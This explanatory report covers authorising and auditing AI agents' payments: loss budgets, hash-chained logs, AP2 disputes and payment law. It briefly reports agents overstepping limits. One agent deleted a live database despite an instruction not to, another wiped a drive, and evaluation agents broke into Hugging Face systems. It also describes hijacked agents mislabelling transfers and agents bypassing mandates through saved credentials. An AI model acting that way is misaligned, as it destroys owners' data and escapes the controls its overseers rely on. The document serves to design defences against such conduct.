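The loss formula does not cover a leaked customer file or a deleted database. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes two recorded incidents of irreversible deletion, neither of which a spending limit would have prevented. In July 2025 an agent deleted a company's live database after acknowledging an instruction not to touch it, and no software enforced the instruction. Another agent, while clearing a project's temporary files, deleted an entire drive in a mode that did not ask for confirmation.

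Money is still a usable measure for some actions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each action for the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other recovery. A draft order that the company can cancel uses little of the budget, while a signed long-term contract uses much more. In their simulation, agents recovered 75% of a purchase's value on average, but the ledger charged 52% to allow for bad outcomes, so a $10,000 order used $5,200 of the budget.

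This method depends on accurate prices. When the researchers charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. The figure was 59% when the event that triggered the purchases also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, and 77% when hijacked agents labelled final transfers as refundable. Trusted software, rather than the agent, should therefore classify each action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge any action the software does not recognise at the most expensive matching rate.

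Other harms have no common unit. Muruaga's scheme gives each resource a harm score, and an agent may use a resource only if the score fits within the agent's remaining allowance. An agent that starts with an allowance of 1.0 and opens a customer database scored at 0.8 has 0.2 left for other resources. The scores are easy to enforce but hard to justify, because they imply that four uses of a 0.2 resource are as harmful as one leak of the database. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets when money, data loss and legal exposure cannot be compared.

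Four simpler controls cover many of these cases. The examples assume the restaurant group's agents.

| Control | Example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count | One change of bank details, or 20 customer records | The permitted action may be the wrong one |
| Reversibility | The agent may archive a record but not delete it | The restore process may fail |
| Waiting period | New bank details take effect after two working days | Nobody may review them in time |
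| Second approval | A second manager approves a two-year supply contract | The manager may approve without reading |

A limit on disclosure should cap records rather than requests, because one request can export a whole database. It also has to be enforced before the agent sends anything, since revocation cannot take back data that a recipient already has.

A waiting period has to be longer than the time a person needs to notice the problem plus the time the revocation takes to reach the verifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a $50,000 trade on a blockchain, which records transactions in successive blocks. The trade cannot execute until 64 blocks after the agent submits it. The owner revokes the agent's authority after 5 blocks, and the revocation becomes final 20 blocks later, so the system rejects the trade with 39 blocks to spare. If she had waited until block 50,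 the revocation would have become final at block 70, too late to guarantee that the trade would be stopped.

Second approval is best for rare, irreversible decisions. Dakota applies it to mandates by requiring that whoever approves, amends or cancels one is not the signer it is bound to. For extra spending, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend a separate allowance with its own record, so that an approved exception doesn't raise the ordinary limit. The number of exceptions also needs a limit, or a hijacked agent could keep asking until somebody agreed.

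### Harms outside the mandate's reach

A mandate does not prevent bad choices within its limits, such as buying £900 of coffee that the café doesn't need. The harm can exceed the budget, for example if a restaurant's agent buys the wrong flour and customers with allergies become ill. A mandate also does not protect against an agent that fails to act. If the café's agent never places an order, it breaks no constraint, but the café runs out of coffee.

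A mandate also doesn't limit what an agent can do through a route that doesn't require one, such as a saved card number, an employee's open session or a flaw in another company's software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evaluation organisation METR reported in August. Closing these routes requires other controls, such as restricting the agent's network access and removing every credential it does not need. The café owner can also give the agent its own bank account with £900 and no overdraft, so that payments from it cannot exceed £900 in total even if nobody checks the mandate.

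## Keeping evidence for audits and disputes

Months after a payment, an auditor may have to work out whether the agent had the authority to make it. That means answering five questions:

- Who granted the authority?
- What did it allow?
- What did the verifier check before the action?
- What happened?
- Are any records missing?

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes that every company store the same random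 task reference, which the provider links to the user's approved limits in a signed record.

The auditor also has to check that nobody has altered the records (integrity) or left any out (completeness). Signatures and hashes are good evidence of integrity but much weaker evidence of completeness. If the café owner's agent placed four orders and the log contains only three, all three can still pass verification.

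The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* warns that an attacker could insert a fake revocation to block a valid mandate, or fake records of use to exhaust it. It therefore requires signatures on both kinds of record by default when the agent is buying something. It also gives each tool call an ID that stays the same across retries, so an auditor does not count a retried order twice.

### A hash-chained log with three records

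In a hash-chained log, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it. Racioppi uses this method in Mandato:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means the two are joined. In Mandato, the content includes the time, the call, the exact mandates that applied, the decision and the result of each constraint check.

Suppose the café's log has three records, and somebody later changes the amount in the second from £290 to £190. The short hashes in the table are made up.

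| Record | Content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted the owner's mandate, £300 an order | 4e1a | 4e1a |
| 2 | Permitted an order for £290 (now £190) | 9b37 | c052 |
| 3 | Refused an order for £2,900 | 27fd | 81e6 |

The second record's hash no longer matches because its content has changed. The third record's content is unchanged, but its hash depends on the second hash, so it doesn't match either. If the forger replaces 9b37 with c052, the second record passes but the third still fails.

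A forger who controls the whole log can replace both hashes, making the altered log consistent. Only someone who kept a copy of the original last hash, 27fd, can detect the change. Deleting the second record breaks the chain, but deleting the third leaves a valid log of two records, so detecting that deletion also requires the saved hash.

### Merkle roots and outside timestamps

The operator therefore has to give the log's current state to somebody outside its control. It can do this for a whole batch of records with a single hash called a Merkle root. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

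root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*))

Changing any record changes the root. To prove that the second record belongs to the batch, the operator supplies *a* and H(*c* ‖ *d*), and the auditor uses them with *b* to recompute the root without seeing the other three records. The proof stays short for large logs because each extra hash doubles the number of records it can cover. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives a sample from a log of 90,210 entries, for which a proof needs at most 17 hashes.

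The operator then sends the root to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The timestamp shows that the records existed by that time, and if any of them is changed later, the records will no longer match the signed root. Racioppi wants to use "qualified" timestamps eventually, which EU law presumes to be accurate.

Timestamping doesn't protect records made since the previous timestamp. Suppose the operator sends the log's root to the timestamping service every hour. The system logs an order at 14:20, and at 14:40 the operator deletes that record and recomputes the later hashes. At 15:00 the service signs the root of the altered log, and every later check passes. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness and suggests shorter intervals or a second party that co-signs the log. Both cost more, and the right interval for Mandato is still an open question.

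An operator could also keep two versions of the log and show each party a different one. Schrock recommends that independent witnesses sign the roots and compare them. Several programs run by the same operator would not count as independent.

An hourly timestamp is also too coarse for some disputes. Under the *Mandate Evidence Specification v1*, a revocation takes effect at the exact time recorded, with no allowance for differences between clocks. If the owner revokes her mandate at noon and the roaster's clock runs two minutes slow, an order that arrives at 12:01 will appear in the roaster's log at 11:59, before the revocation. The next hourly timestamp, at 13:00, would not reveal the error.

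### Finding missing records

Mandato tries to prevent gaps in the log by recording every decision at its proxy, the relay between the agent and its tools. The tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so an agent can't avoid the log by contacting a tool directly. Racioppi plans to test this by deliberately crashing parts of the system and comparing the calls that reached the tools with those in the log. The goal is a record of every call, but the test has produced no results yet.

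An auditor can use the log, the timestamped roots and public keys to check that no record has disappeared since its root was timestamped. Racioppi claims that these are enough to verify completeness without trusting the operator. That seems too strong, because they don't show whether a tool server refused all other connections or whether the agent had a saved card number to use elsewhere.

For payments, the auditor can compare the log with a source outside the operator's control. *Cedulon* (2026), an Internet-Draft from September, proposes checking receipts against an authenticated extract from the payment system. If the café's bank statement lists four payments to the roasters and the log has receipts for three, the auditor knows which payment to investigate. A change to a supplier's bank details is harder to check this way because no money moves, so the auditor would need the accounting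 system's history.

### Personal data and later approvals

A complete log can reveal a person's address, medicines or spending habits. Mandate can store a hash of a sensitive value instead of the value itself. In a dispute, someone who kept the original reveals it, and the auditor checks that its hash matches the stored one.

As with AP2's checkout hash, a plain hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess, such as a phone number. Schrock's format allows salted hashes, where software adds a random string (the salt) to the value before hashing it, so an attacker has to guess the salt as well. Deleting the value and the salt later leaves the hash chain intact, but nobody can then prove what the value was.

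Names can still enter a log through other fields. The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* requires a principal identifier that contains no personal data, but it also has an optional display name, and its sample contains "Alice (shopping)". Free text written by an agent can also expose customer details or parts of a prompt, so Schrock prefers standard codes where they are sufficient. Even a random reference can link a person's activity across companies, so Luitel, writing in Stuff, recommends keeping it short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

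Because old records must not change, Mandato handles later approval by adding a record. Suppose the proxy refuses a £320 order at 10:20 because the price of beans has risen above the café owner's limit. If she approves the order that afternoon, she signs a ratification that refers to the refusal. An auditor can then see both decisions and which came first. Once the morning's root has a timestamp, nobody can add an approval that appears to come from before 10:20.

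### AP2's dispute check

AP2 has no common log. In a dispute, somebody collects the checkout mandate, the payment mandate and the receipt for each, then checks that they belong together. AP2 prescribes these steps:

1. Verify the checkout mandate by the same rules the merchant applied at purchase, including the constraints.
2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout and compare it with the hash in the checkout mandate.
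3. Hash the closed checkout mandate and compare the result with the reference in the checkout receipt.
4. Verify the payment mandate, using the checkout hash to confirm that it pays for this basket.
5. Hash the closed payment mandate and compare the result with the reference in the payment receipt.

A checkout receipt in AP2 also records its issuer, the time, whether the merchant accepted the mandate, and any error code. If all five steps succeed, AP2 treats the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw.

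These steps cover only one purchase. They cannot show whether the café owner's agent exceeded her £900 budget, because that depends on earlier payments. They also cannot reveal a fifth order if nobody produced records of it.

Getting the records may be difficult. The merchant can supply the checkout mandate and its receipt, while the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. Of the five roles in AP2, only the shopping agent can supply both pairs, and AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. The agent can't alter the signed records undetected, but it can withhold them. AP2 suggests that a party holding the payment mandate could use its transaction ID to request the checkout from the merchant, but does not define how that request would work.

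AP2 also does not specify how long each company must keep its records or how to resolve disputes. If the roaster deletes its checkout records after 30 days and the owner complains after 60, the payment mandate still contains the checkout hash, but nobody can recover the basket's contents from it. Her agent's copy may then be the only one left. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence connecting the records of different companies.

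### Schrock's authorisation receipts

Schrock's format is for rare, high-risk actions and requires a named person to approve one exact action before it happens. It is an individual Internet-Draft, now in its thirteenth version, dated 16 August 2026. Its IETF page lists no publication stream, so the draft has no formal standing as a standard.

For the restaurant group's change of bank details, the process would be:

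1. The agent proposes the change. The software writes the supplier, the new account and other details in a fixed format and hashes them.
2. The finance director's device displays the change. She uses a fingerprint or PIN to sign a document containing the hash, the exact version of the company's policy, the system that may carry out the change, a random number and an expiry time.
3. The accounting system checks her approval and marks it as used, so nobody can use it there again.
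4. The software assembles the receipt from the action, the signature, the record of use and a Merkle proof that the receipt is in a log.

The company can require two or more approvers, and the agent can't be one of them. The device signs refusals as well as approvals, so the evidence includes both. An auditor can later check the receipt offline, using keys from a source the auditor trusts.

Such a receipt ties the director's approval to a key listed under her name in a company directory. Schrock notes that it does not prove that she understood the change, that the accounting system carried it out, or that her key is still valid today. If the firm that runs the approval software also controls the directory, it could list its own key under her name. Schrock therefore wants the company to hold the directory's signing key, or a second party to confirm each new entry.

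Someone who steals the director's key in October could sign a change and date it August, and the signature would be valid. Any signed mandate can be backdated this way. Only independent evidence of timing, such as a root that a timestamping service signed in August, can distinguish the forgery from a genuine approval. When the timing matters and no such evidence exists, Schrock's verifier must return "indeterminate".

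The times in these receipts can also help an auditor judge how carefully people reviewed the requests. In Schrock's sample receipt for a $2.4 million transfer, the approver signed three minutes and 35 seconds after the software prepared the request. If most approvals took only a second or two, or nobody ever refused a request, the auditor would have reason to doubt that anyone read the requests.

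| | AP2 | Schrock |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | Limits in advance, or one exact purchase | One exact action |
| Whose key signs for the person | The user's wallet or the agent provider | The approver's own key, in the recommended form |
| Evidence about the outcome | Receipts from the merchant and the payment processor | A record that the approval was used, but no proof that the action succeeded |
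| Proof of inclusion in a log | Not part of the dispute check | Merkle proof with a signed root |
| Best use | Purchases, including routine ones | Rare, high-risk actions |

Like any exact approval, Schrock's design suits the bank details better than routine coffee orders. It is also at an early stage. A separately written verifier passed 164 test cases in July 2026, but those tests do not cover the current version. The reference software lacks three safeguards that the draft requires, including one that downgrades the evidence when the approval firm controls the directory.

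### A dispute over decaf

Suppose the café owner told her agent on Monday to reorder "our usual beans". The agent drafted a checkout mandate that accepted either the house blend or its decaf version, and she approved it on a screen run by the agent's provider. On Thursday the agent bought 20 bags of decaf at £14.50 each. The £290 total is below her £300 ceiling, but she sells almost no decaf and disputes the purchase.

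All five steps of AP2's check succeed. The records still leave several questions undecided:

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The provider's key signed limits that allowed both blends | Whether the owner noticed the decaf on the list |
| Signed checkout | The roaster offered 20 bags of decaf for £290 | Whether its product page was misleading |
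| Closed mandates | The agent's key signed for that exact basket | Why the agent chose decaf, and whether anyone had manipulated it |
| Receipts | The roaster and its payment processor accepted the mandates | Whether the roaster delivered what it had offered |

The roaster has a good case because it accepted an order that met every constraint. If the mandate had listed only the regular blend, the first step would have failed, and the records would have shown that the roaster accepted an order it should have refused.

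An investigator also needs the owner's original words to find out whether the agent misread her. She asked for "our usual beans", which suggests the agent made a mistake when it added decaf to the draft, although she then approved it. If she had written "either blend is fine", adding decaf would have followed her instruction.

Luitel proposes that the provider keep the user's original request so that investigators can compare it with the approved limits. But the provider has an interest in what they find, since its own agent may have caused the mistake. Including a hash of the request in the signed mandate would let investigators detect later changes to the text. The user should also keep a copy, because the text can't be recovered from the hash if the provider deletes it.

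Better evidence about the terms of sale might settle the dispute without anyone having to decide who was at fault. *Cedulon* proposes a signed statement, made before payment, that describes the goods and includes a cancellation condition and a hash of the acceptance criteria. If the roaster had agreed to take back unopened bags, the owner could return the decaf regardless of what her agent had misunderstood.

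### Whether the records help the buyer

Fortune ran Luitel's article on 24 August 2026 under a more critical headline. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls this tracking "no help when it buys something you didn't approve". The article itself makes the narrower point that AP2 records can show what each party saw, but AP2 does not decide who bears the loss.

The headline is too broad for cases where the agent exceeds its limits. In the shirt example, a retailer that required a mandate would have found no permission to buy and refused the order. If it had accepted the order anyway, the lack of a valid mandate would have supported the buyer's complaint.

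The objection is much stronger when a purchase is within the limits, as with the decaf. The mandate chain may even weaken the owner's position, because it gives the roaster proof that the order was permitted. The records help her only if they show that someone else made a mistake, such as a draft that did not match her instruction.

Assigning liability fairly requires knowing what the agent was allowed to do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's analysis, calls this a threshold question under the general law of agency, although courts have yet to apply that law to autonomous AI systems. For example, a rule that made providers pay for drafting mistakes would require evidence that distinguished those mistakes from the merchant's errors.

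Good evidence does not guarantee a refund. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US rules presume that a consumer authorised a transfer if she gave the agent her payment credentials, even if the transfer went beyond what she intended. Courtney Robinson of the open-finance platform Akoya said in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026) that companies are still negotiating among themselves who pays for unintended purchases.

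## What financial regulators require and might require

A bank normally has to refund a payment that the payer didn't authorise, so the first legal question in a dispute is usually whether she authorised it. A mandate chain can help to answer that question, but the main payment laws in Europe and the United States predate shopping agents. They were mostly written for cases where a person approves each payment herself or lets a named company collect money from her account, and an open mandate held by an agent fits neither case.

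### One amount and one payee

The EU law in force is the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, which covers banks, card issuers and other licensed payment firms. Article 97 requires strong customer authentication when a payer starts an electronic payment. She has to identify herself with at least two independent elements of different kinds, chosen from something she knows (such as a PIN), something she has (such as a phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, Article 97 also requires dynamic linking, which ties her approval to a specific amount and payee.

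Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which contains the technical rules, sets four conditions:

- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts matches the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

A closed mandate that the principal signs herself fits these conditions well, but an open mandate does not. Suppose the café owner were in Lisbon and allowed orders of up to €300 from either of two roasters. On Monday there would be no single amount or payee to compute a code from. On Thursday the agent would have both, but the owner would be away and would see neither. The agent could sign with its own key, but that key counts at most as something she has, and the law requires a second element.

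The Delegated Regulation lets banks skip strong authentication in some cases. One exemption covers online payments of up to €30, within a limit of €100 in total or five consecutive payments. Another covers payments of up to €500 that the bank's analysis rates as low-risk. A €290 card payment falls in that exemption's top band, which is open only to providers with a fraud rate of 0.01% or less.

The exemption for trusted payees comes closest to the coffee mandate. The owner could put both roasters on a list at her bank, using strong authentication once, and the bank could then skip it for later payments to them. But the exemption has no ceiling on the amount, so something else would have to enforce the €300 limit. Banks also have reason to be cautious with exemptions, because if a bank skips strong authentication and the payment is unauthorised, the payer bears none of the loss unless she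 acted fraudulently.

### Permission for a payee to collect

European law already uses "mandate" to mean a payer's permission for a payee to collect money, as in a direct debit. The payer approves the mandate once, and the payee later requests each amount. Under AP2, an agent, not the payee, holds the mandate.

Article 76 of PSD2 gives a payer the right to a refund of a payment she authorised if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the payee took more than she could reasonably have expected. Her bank can ask her to prove both points. For direct debits in euros, she doesn't need a reason. In either case, she has eight weeks to request the refund.

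The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the final compromise text, dated 17 April 2026. Member states' ambassadors approved the deal five days later (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

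Sartor and Orban (2026) report in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* that the regulation was still a proposal in September 2026, with the Parliament's plenary vote and formal adoption to come. They expected firms to have to comply in the first half of 2028. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) gives the same estimate, since the regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and most of it applies 21 months later. If publication slipped to December 2026, firms would have to comply in autumn 2028.

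The new text leaves strong authentication largely unchanged, including the link to a specific amount and payee. It also clarifies the rules for payments that a payee starts and adds a new kind of recurring bank transfer in Article 85a.

| Payment under the new text | When the payer authenticates | Refund of an authorised payment |
|---|---|---|
| Online payment that the payer places | At each payment, for an exact amount and payee | None for an unexpected amount, because she approved the exact figure |
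| Card payment that the merchant starts under a mandate | When she sets up the mandate remotely with her bank involved | If the amount was open and higher than she could reasonably expect |
| Direct debit | When she sets up the mandate remotely with her bank directly involved | Within eight weeks, without a reason |
| Recurring transfer under Article 85a | When she sets up the agreement with her bank | If the amount was open and higher than she could reasonably expect |

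The recurring transfer is the most promising for agents. The payer and payee first agree on how often payments may occur, how large they may be, and when the amount may vary. The payer then tells her bank to make transfers that follow this agreement. The café owner could make one such agreement with each roaster. According to the Council of the EU, payers should be able to use these transfers from the day the regulation enters into force, well before most other rules apply.

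But the agreement must be with a particular payee, so "any shop that sells this camera" would not work. The articles on authentication also do not settle whether an agent's order breaks the conditions. Strong authentication is unnecessary for a merchant-initiated payment only if the payment happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer", and Article 85a similarly requires that the payer need take no further action. If the café's agent orders beans on Thursday and the roaster then requests the money, a court could treat the order as the owner's involvement, because the agent acted for her, or could equally find that she did nothing after Monday.

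### Consent, limits and proof under the new EU text

EU law may still allow open mandates despite the difficulty with authentication. Article 49 of the new text lets a payer consent to a series of payments in any form she and her provider agree on, and a signed mandate could be that form. The law firm Osborne Clarke likewise considers the concept of agent payments permissible in the EU, and says the hard part is designing a form of delegation that complies with the rules.

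Article 49 also provides that if a payer withdraws her consent to a series of payments, any later payment in the series counts as unauthorised. A bank that kept paying because its revocation list was an hour old would therefore probably owe her a refund.

Who may check the mandate depends on how the agent pays. Some agents will work through a payment initiation service, a licensed firm that starts transfers from the payer's bank account at the payer's request. Article 49 forbids the bank from verifying the consent the payer gave to such a firm. The rule stops banks from obstructing competitors, but it also means they can't act as a second verifier. The initiation firm would itself have to check the mandate, and it may not change the amount or the payee.

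Under Article 51, a bank must let customers set a maximum for each payment or for a period, with different limits for different payment instruments, and must refuse any payment that would exceed the maximum. A customer who raises a limit remotely must use strong authentication, and the increase takes effect after four hours unless she has changed or switched off the delay. A café owner who gave her agent a separate card could cap it at €300 a payment and €900 a month through her bank. An attacker who controlled the agent could not raise these limits without her authentication. The article does not require banks to offer a list of permitted payees.

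The new text also changes what a bank must prove when a customer denies authorising a payment. Article 72 of PSD2 requires proof that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, while Article 55 of the new text requires proof that it was authorised. Under both laws, a record of successful authentication is not necessarily enough by itself. A bank with only a log showing a valid token would be in a weak position. If it also had the signed mandate, it could show what the customer agreed to, so banks have a practical reason to ask for AP2's dispute records.

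A customer who gives an agent her banking password takes a larger risk. The new text requires her to take all reasonable steps to keep such credentials safe. If she loses them through ordinary carelessness, she bears at most €50 of the resulting unauthorised payments, and usually nothing if she could not have noticed the loss. If she was grossly negligent, she bears the full loss. The text does not specify whether sharing a password with an agent is grossly negligent. She can avoid this uncertainty by giving the agent its own key and a narrow mandate.

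Manipulation before the signature is harder to classify. In Aviv and colleagues' camera test, merchant-supplied text led the user to approve too high a limit. According to the preamble to the new regulation, someone may authorise a payment on "manipulated premises", and courts should consider the circumstances. But the new refund right for authorised payments that result from fraud covers consumers deceived by somebody posing as their own bank, and would not cover those misled by a product page.

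Companies that provide agents might also need a licence, since the new text bars unlicensed firms from offering payment services. The text excludes commercial agents who negotiate or conclude purchases for only one side, which rules out marketplaces that act for both. A service that shops solely for the buyer might try to use this exclusion. The European Banking Authority is due to write guidelines on it.

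### The American rule on sharing access

In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit-card payments. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Her loss is limited to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering it, and to $500 in most other cases. She can lose more if she does not report the transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

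A consumer loses much of this protection when she shares access. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if it is made by someone to whom she "furnished" her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary, this holds even if the person exceeds the authority she gave. If she lends a co-worker her debit card for a $20 lunch and he spends $200, she is liable for the full $200.

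Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so software is not one. Lawyers could treat the agent in at least three ways:

- The agent is the consumer's tool, like a browser, so she started the transfer herself.
- The company that provides the agent is the person to whom she furnished access.
- Nobody to whom she furnished access started the transfer, so the bank has to show that she authorised it.

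The consumer would bear the loss under the first two readings, and Goodwin's presumption that a consumer who hands over her credentials has authorised the transfer supports the same result. The third reading is better for her, but it seems weakest when she gave the provider her card number and asked it to shop.

Giving the agent its own token might change the result. Regulation E defines an access device as something "that may be used by the consumer" to start transfers. If only the agent can use the token, the consumer arguably never furnished an access device, so the exception might not apply to a purchase above the token's limit. Courts need not accept this inference from the definition, but it is another reason to prefer scoped tokens to saved card numbers.

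A private agreement cannot waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law on which Regulation E is based. Citi's term that makes customers bear losses from outside agents, even after a hack, therefore cannot remove the act's protections and matters mainly where the act provides none.

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Its test for unauthorised use also considers apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that someone may act for her. A shop could argue that an agent with a valid card and a signed mandate had such authority. That argument would be weaker if the mandate clearly prohibited the purchase and the shop had read it.

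### Recurring payments and business payments in the United States

Regulation E has separate rules for preauthorised transfers, which recur at substantially regular intervals. The consumer must authorise them in writing, by signature or a similar form of authentication, and receive a copy. She can stop a payment by telling her bank at least three business days before it is due. If the amount will differ from the last one, the payee or the bank must notify her ten days in advance. She can choose to receive this notice only when the amount falls outside an agreed range.

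This last rule is the closest American precedent for a mandate with a price range. A consumer might accept monthly coffee deliveries costing $30 to $50 and receive a notice only when one will cost more. But the rule would not cover an agent that orders "whenever stock runs low", because it does not pay at regular intervals.

Regulation E does not cover business accounts. For bank transfers between businesses, states apply Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under Article 4A, if a business and its bank have agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders, the business can be bound by an order that nobody authorised. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure in good faith.

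The bank must also show that it complied with any written agreement or instruction restricting which orders it may accept. An American restaurant group could use this rule to turn part of a mandate into a legal limit. If the group instructed its bank in writing to accept its agent's orders only for listed suppliers and up to $1,000, the bank could lose its protection by ignoring the instruction. The bank must have a reasonable chance to act on the instruction, and it need not follow one that conflicts with an existing written agreement.

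Even when the bank has followed the procedure, the business can recover the money if it proves that the order was caused neither by someone it had entrusted with payments nor by someone who gained access through a source it controlled. If an agent were hijacked on the restaurant group's own computers, the group probably couldn't prove this. Businesses therefore have more reason than consumers to limit what the agent can send.

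### India's e-mandates

India already has a system in which people approve recurring payments in advance within limits. The Reserve Bank of India introduced its e-mandate rules for cards in 2019 and later extended them to other payment methods. They work as follows:

1. The customer registers the mandate with an extra factor of authentication, such as a one-time code. She can fix the amount or set a maximum.
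2. At least 24 hours before each payment, her bank sends a notice with the merchant, the amount and the date.
3. She can cancel that payment or the whole mandate.
4. If she does nothing, payments up to a regulatory ceiling go through without further authentication. She has to approve larger ones individually.

The central bank raised the general ceiling from ₹2,000 in 2019 to ₹5,000 in 2021 and ₹15,000 in 2022. In December 2023 it set a ceiling of ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual-fund subscriptions and credit-card bills. It later removed the advance notice for automatic top-ups of road-toll and transit balances, because nobody can predict a day ahead when a balance will run low.

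An open mandate could use the same strong approval at the start, personal maximum and regulatory ceiling. The notice would also give the café owner a day to stop an order for beans she does not need. But an agent buying concert tickets cannot wait 24 hours. The Indian rules also cover only recurring payments, so a single purchase from an unknown shop would not qualify.

India's experience also shows that such rules take time to introduce. The Reserve Bank extended the compliance deadline by six months, to the end of September 2021, because banks and merchants were not ready.

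### What regulators are considering

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards rewriting payment rules for agents. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British payment firms, said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments", according to Payment Expert (2026). The FCA had previously preferred to apply existing rules to new technology.

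The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that ran from 14 July to 6 October 2026, acknowledges that the current regulations predate AI and may not fully accommodate agents. It asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, but does not propose answers.

The consultation also says the government intends to create a right of access for variable recurring payments, in which a licensed firm takes changing amounts from a customer's account within limits the customer has approved. One option would require banks to let such a firm "lodge a payment mandate" for a series of payments. The proposal isn't specifically about AI, but it would give British agents a legal way to use something close to an open mandate.

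British lawyers mostly agree on where the problems are. Pinsent Masons argues that strong authentication was designed for payments that people start, so it is poorly suited to agents that make many purchases. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* notes that a separate government plan for AI in financial services identifies uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption. The UK's competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that general consumer law already applies to purchases by agents, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

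EU regulators have been less specific. The European Banking Authority examined how the EU's AI Act fits with banking and payments law in November 2025 and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector*. Its review did not address who bears the loss from an agent's purchase. *Agentic AI in Embedded Finance* (2026), from the Euro Banking Association, a separate industry body, recommends explicit limits on what agents may decide, end-to-end audit trails, a clear allocation of liability, and human checkpoints for critical decisions.

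In the United States, the AI AGENT Act would cover agents that users authorise in a documented, limited and revocable way. Fortune reports that it would direct NIST to identify protocols or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. The bill would not by itself change the exception in Regulation E.

### A $180 mistake inside a $200 limit

Suppose a consumer lets an agent spend up to $200 on a coffee grinder from any of three shops. The agent buys a correctly described grinder for $180, but it cannot grind finely enough for her espresso machine. The amount is not unusual, since Birch (2026) writes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Meta reported an average of over $200 for purchases through its Muse agent.

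The table compares this case with three variations. The EU column uses the same figures in euros and assumes her bank accepted the payment under the agent's mandate. The US column covers bank accounts and debit cards.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss in the EU | Who probably bears it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong grinder within the limit | The buyer, unless she returns it | The buyer, unless the shop takes it back |
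| An attacker made the agent choose it within the limit | Unsettled | Unsettled, but the buyer if she gave the agent her card details |
| The agent spent 250, above the limit | The bank, unless the buyer was grossly negligent | The buyer if she gave the agent her card details; unsettled if it had its own limited token |
| The agent paid after she had withdrawn permission and told the bank | The bank | The bank |

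In the basic case, the payment was authorised under both US and European rules. The buyer does not qualify for the European refund for an unexpected amount, because she had approved up to 200 and the grinder cost 180. If she paid by direct debit, she could reclaim the money within eight weeks without giving a reason. But that refund would not cancel the sale, so the shop could still demand payment.

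A European buyer's best protection is consumer law. She can cancel most online purchases of goods from a business within 14 days without giving a reason, though she may have to pay for the return. Exceptions include custom-made goods and tickets for an event on a fixed date. The United States has no such general right for online purchases, so an American buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

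Card networks add their own dispute rules, which bind banks and merchants by contract. These rules typically cover fraud, goods that never arrive and goods that do not match their description. A grinder that arrives as described fits none of these categories. In April 2026, American Express introduced purchase protection for agents, which The Payments Association describes as the first from a card network. Depending on its terms, such protection could cover mistakes that the ordinary categories leave out.

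The attack is the hardest case. Under the EU's new text, a payment is unauthorised if a third party starts or modifies it without the payer's consent. She could argue that the attacker did this by controlling the agent. The bank would reply that she had consented to any grinder up to 200 and that the payment was within that limit. Her argument for a refund seems stronger if the attacker took over the agent's software or key than if a shop's product text influenced the agent's choice, because in the second case the agent still made the purchase under her mandate, even though it chose badly.

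EU and US rules differ most clearly when the agent spends 250, which is more than the mandate allows. In the EU, a limit in the mandate also limits the consumer's consent, so a payment above it is unauthorised and she would have a strong claim against her bank. In the United States, a consumer who has shared her card details may be liable for everything the agent spends until she notifies the bank, so she may have no claim under the same mandate.

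### Requirements a regulator could derive

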